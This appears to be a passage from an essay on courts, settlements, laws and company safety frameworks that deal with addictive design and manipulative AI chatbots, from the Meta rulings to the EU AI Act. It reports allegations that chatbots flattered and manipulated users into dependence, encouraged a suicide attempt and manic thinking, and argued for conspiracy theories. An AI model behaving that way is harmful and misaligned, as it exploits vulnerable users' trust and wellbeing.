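The New Mexico judge explained why courts leave ranking alone. In First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Bryan Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations help make Meta's apps addictive to teenagers, but he ordered no changes to them. He thought such an order could violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. It would also have bound Meta but not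 its competitors. He instead limited minors to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, which affects only those who average more than about three hours a day.

Much like the two shops with AI sales assistants, Meta could lose customers if it alone held back, and its settlement with the states tries to address this. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent rules, Meta must pay the states more and limit teenagers' use more strictly. The condition can lapse if a new app then wins five million teenage users who each spend at least half an hour a day on it.

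In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. A law scholar writing in Fortune (2026) sees Meta's settlement as a way to constrain TikTok and YouTube. That is probably part of Meta's motive, but teenagers could still benefit. The settlement's bigger weakness is that it doesn't cover AI chatbots, so a teenager who reaches the Instagram limit can switch to a companion app for the rest of the evening.

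Settling also keeps evidence out of public view. Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, accused the companies of "running away" from test cases when they settled with the first school district. Trials expose internal research, such as a 2022 Meta presentation that found signs of problematic use in 18.3% of teenage Instagram users over one week. The New Mexico judge relied on such documents, and a cautious company lawyer could conclude that not doing the research is safer. The states' settlement does give an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data, but the public will see only summaries.

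### Chatbot companies in court

Lawsuits against chatbot companies began later, but product changes have already followed. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These conversations were its main product, though the company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. By then, Sewell Setzer's mother and other parents had sued, and regulators were asking questions. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including hers, on undisclosed terms.

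OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued. The timing suggests the lawsuit at least sped up their release.

OpenAI now faces much larger opponents. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Those eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent. No court has yet tested these allegations.

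Private plaintiffs are suing too. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, according to *From murders to suicides* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Lawyers will have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, which is difficult when the person was already ill. But they will also have transcripts, which record what the chatbot told each person in far more detail than a social media feed could.

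If the states win mainly because OpenAI misled people about safety, the company could change its safety claims without changing the model. Warnings are easy to add, and they may have as little effect as the ones in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment.

Judge Biedscheid went further than warnings and ordered Meta to prevent minors from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. He remarked on the company's "exasperated surprise" that teenagers didn't use the chatbots as instructed, and ruled that misuse was foreseeable. The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS.

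### Laws on manipulation and companion chatbots

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. For the ban to apply, that decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, but the operator need not have intended the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

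It is hardest to prove what people would have done otherwise. Suppose a companion app tests a guilt-inducing message on 1,000 users, and 60 of them buy an expensive upgrade, compared with 40 in a control group of the same size. The message probably caused about 20 purchases, but nobody can tell which 20 of the 60 buyers wouldn't have bought the upgrade without it. The Act also protects groups, so a regulator might be able to use the total. But the company holds the test results, and the regulator would still have to show that the upgrade did significant harm.

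A court can work with a rough estimate, as an American jury did in the New Mexico case against Meta. Jurors had to decide how many minors would have stayed away from Meta's apps if they had been properly informed of the risks. They settled on 75,000 violations, at $5,000 each. Instagram had about 195,000 users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024. The jury had no experiment that could have identified the 75,000, and a European court might demand more precise evidence.

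The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces. The Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on the text, which usually takes years, so companion apps don't have to comply with it yet.

New York and California passed some of the first American laws on companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. California's law took effect in January 2026. It has similar rules on suicide, requires break reminders for users the operator knows are minors, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

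An early version of the California bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that requirement. So a companion app can follow the disclosure and suicide rules and still make an adult feel guilty for saying goodbye.

New York has gone further with social media. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state has issued final rules under its SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts algorithmic feeds for minors unless a parent consents. That restriction is close to what Judge Biedscheid thought he could not order, so companies have an obvious argument for challenging it.

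The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into chatbot companies is a study, so the agency would have to bring a separate case to punish anyone. The inquiry may still influence companies that expect such a case.

### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. The company graded each model's risk from low to critical, and promised not to release one that still scored high after safeguards. GPT-4o's written arguments scored just above the threshold for medium risk.

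In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracked. The revised framework focused on severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and required that a tracked risk be measurable and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, including its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

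This reasoning has some merit, because Velez and colleagues' covert assistant barely persuaded anyone, and it is hard to see how such a chatbot could kill thousands of people. But the new criteria also exclude harm that builds up slowly across many users, which is the most plausible way for a widely used persuasive chatbot to do damage.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model that reaches this threshold needs a safety review before release. Google therefore has to keep testing for manipulation, which OpenAI's framework no longer requires.

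The difference may affect everyday products very little because the threshold is so high. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still argued readily for conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update ten days after publishing the revised framework, but the old category would not necessarily have stopped it, because a model can become more sycophantic without getting better at changing people's minds.

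These frameworks are also voluntary. OpenAI's revised version lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which makes the commitment less reliable as competition increases.

### Health advice and political speech

Rules against persuasion can also restrict useful persuasion. A chatbot that convinces smokers to quit and one that sells them a fake cure would both score well on a test of persuasive power. The AI Act addresses this by limiting its ban to cases involving significant harm, and its preamble says the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment or ordinary advertising. A health charity's lawyer might still delete a line such as "your daughter wants you at her wedding", which some smokers may need to hear. Costello and colleagues' results with GPT-4o suggest that a rule against false claims would burden the charity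 less.

Political manipulation is harder to ban, because governments could use the ban against their critics. The First Amendment strictly limits what American lawmakers can do about political persuasion, though it doesn't stop OpenAI from banning campaign work on its own products. Such a ban could prevent a candidate like Ace Parsi from using ChatGPT to ask voters what they care about, while a well-funded opponent could still hire a contractor to run a downloadable model.

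Keller has a similar concern about the social media settlements. State officials got companies to promise changes that the First Amendment might have prevented the states from imposing by law, and the users affected had no real chance to object. Jackson (2026) found in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that observers were divided, and that child-safety advocates welcomed many of the same protections. Time limits and quieter notifications seem easier to defend than rules about what a feed may recommend, since they don't depend on anyone's opinions.

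### Systems that persuade nobody

Most of these pressures apply only when someone gets hurt or notices the deception. A campaign chatbot that fails to change anyone's vote gives nobody a reason to sue, and the AI Act's ban probably doesn't apply to it. An operator accused of manipulation could even defend itself by citing a test in which its system failed to persuade people.

Exposure can stop a weak system. OpenAI closes the accounts of covert influence operations because they are deceptive, even when hardly anyone has read their posts. But their operators can open new accounts or switch to a model they run themselves.

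Whoever pays for a system that doesn't persuade can decide to stop it. For example, a candidate could pay part of a contractor's fee only if an independent test found that the chatbot had changed voters' minds. A contractor with an effective chatbot would want a higher fee, since the test might miss a real effect. If the test had an 80% chance of detecting it, a $10,000 payment would have to rise to $12,500 to be worth the same on average. If the contractor refused even at that price, the candidate would have some evidence that the contractor doubts the chatbot works.
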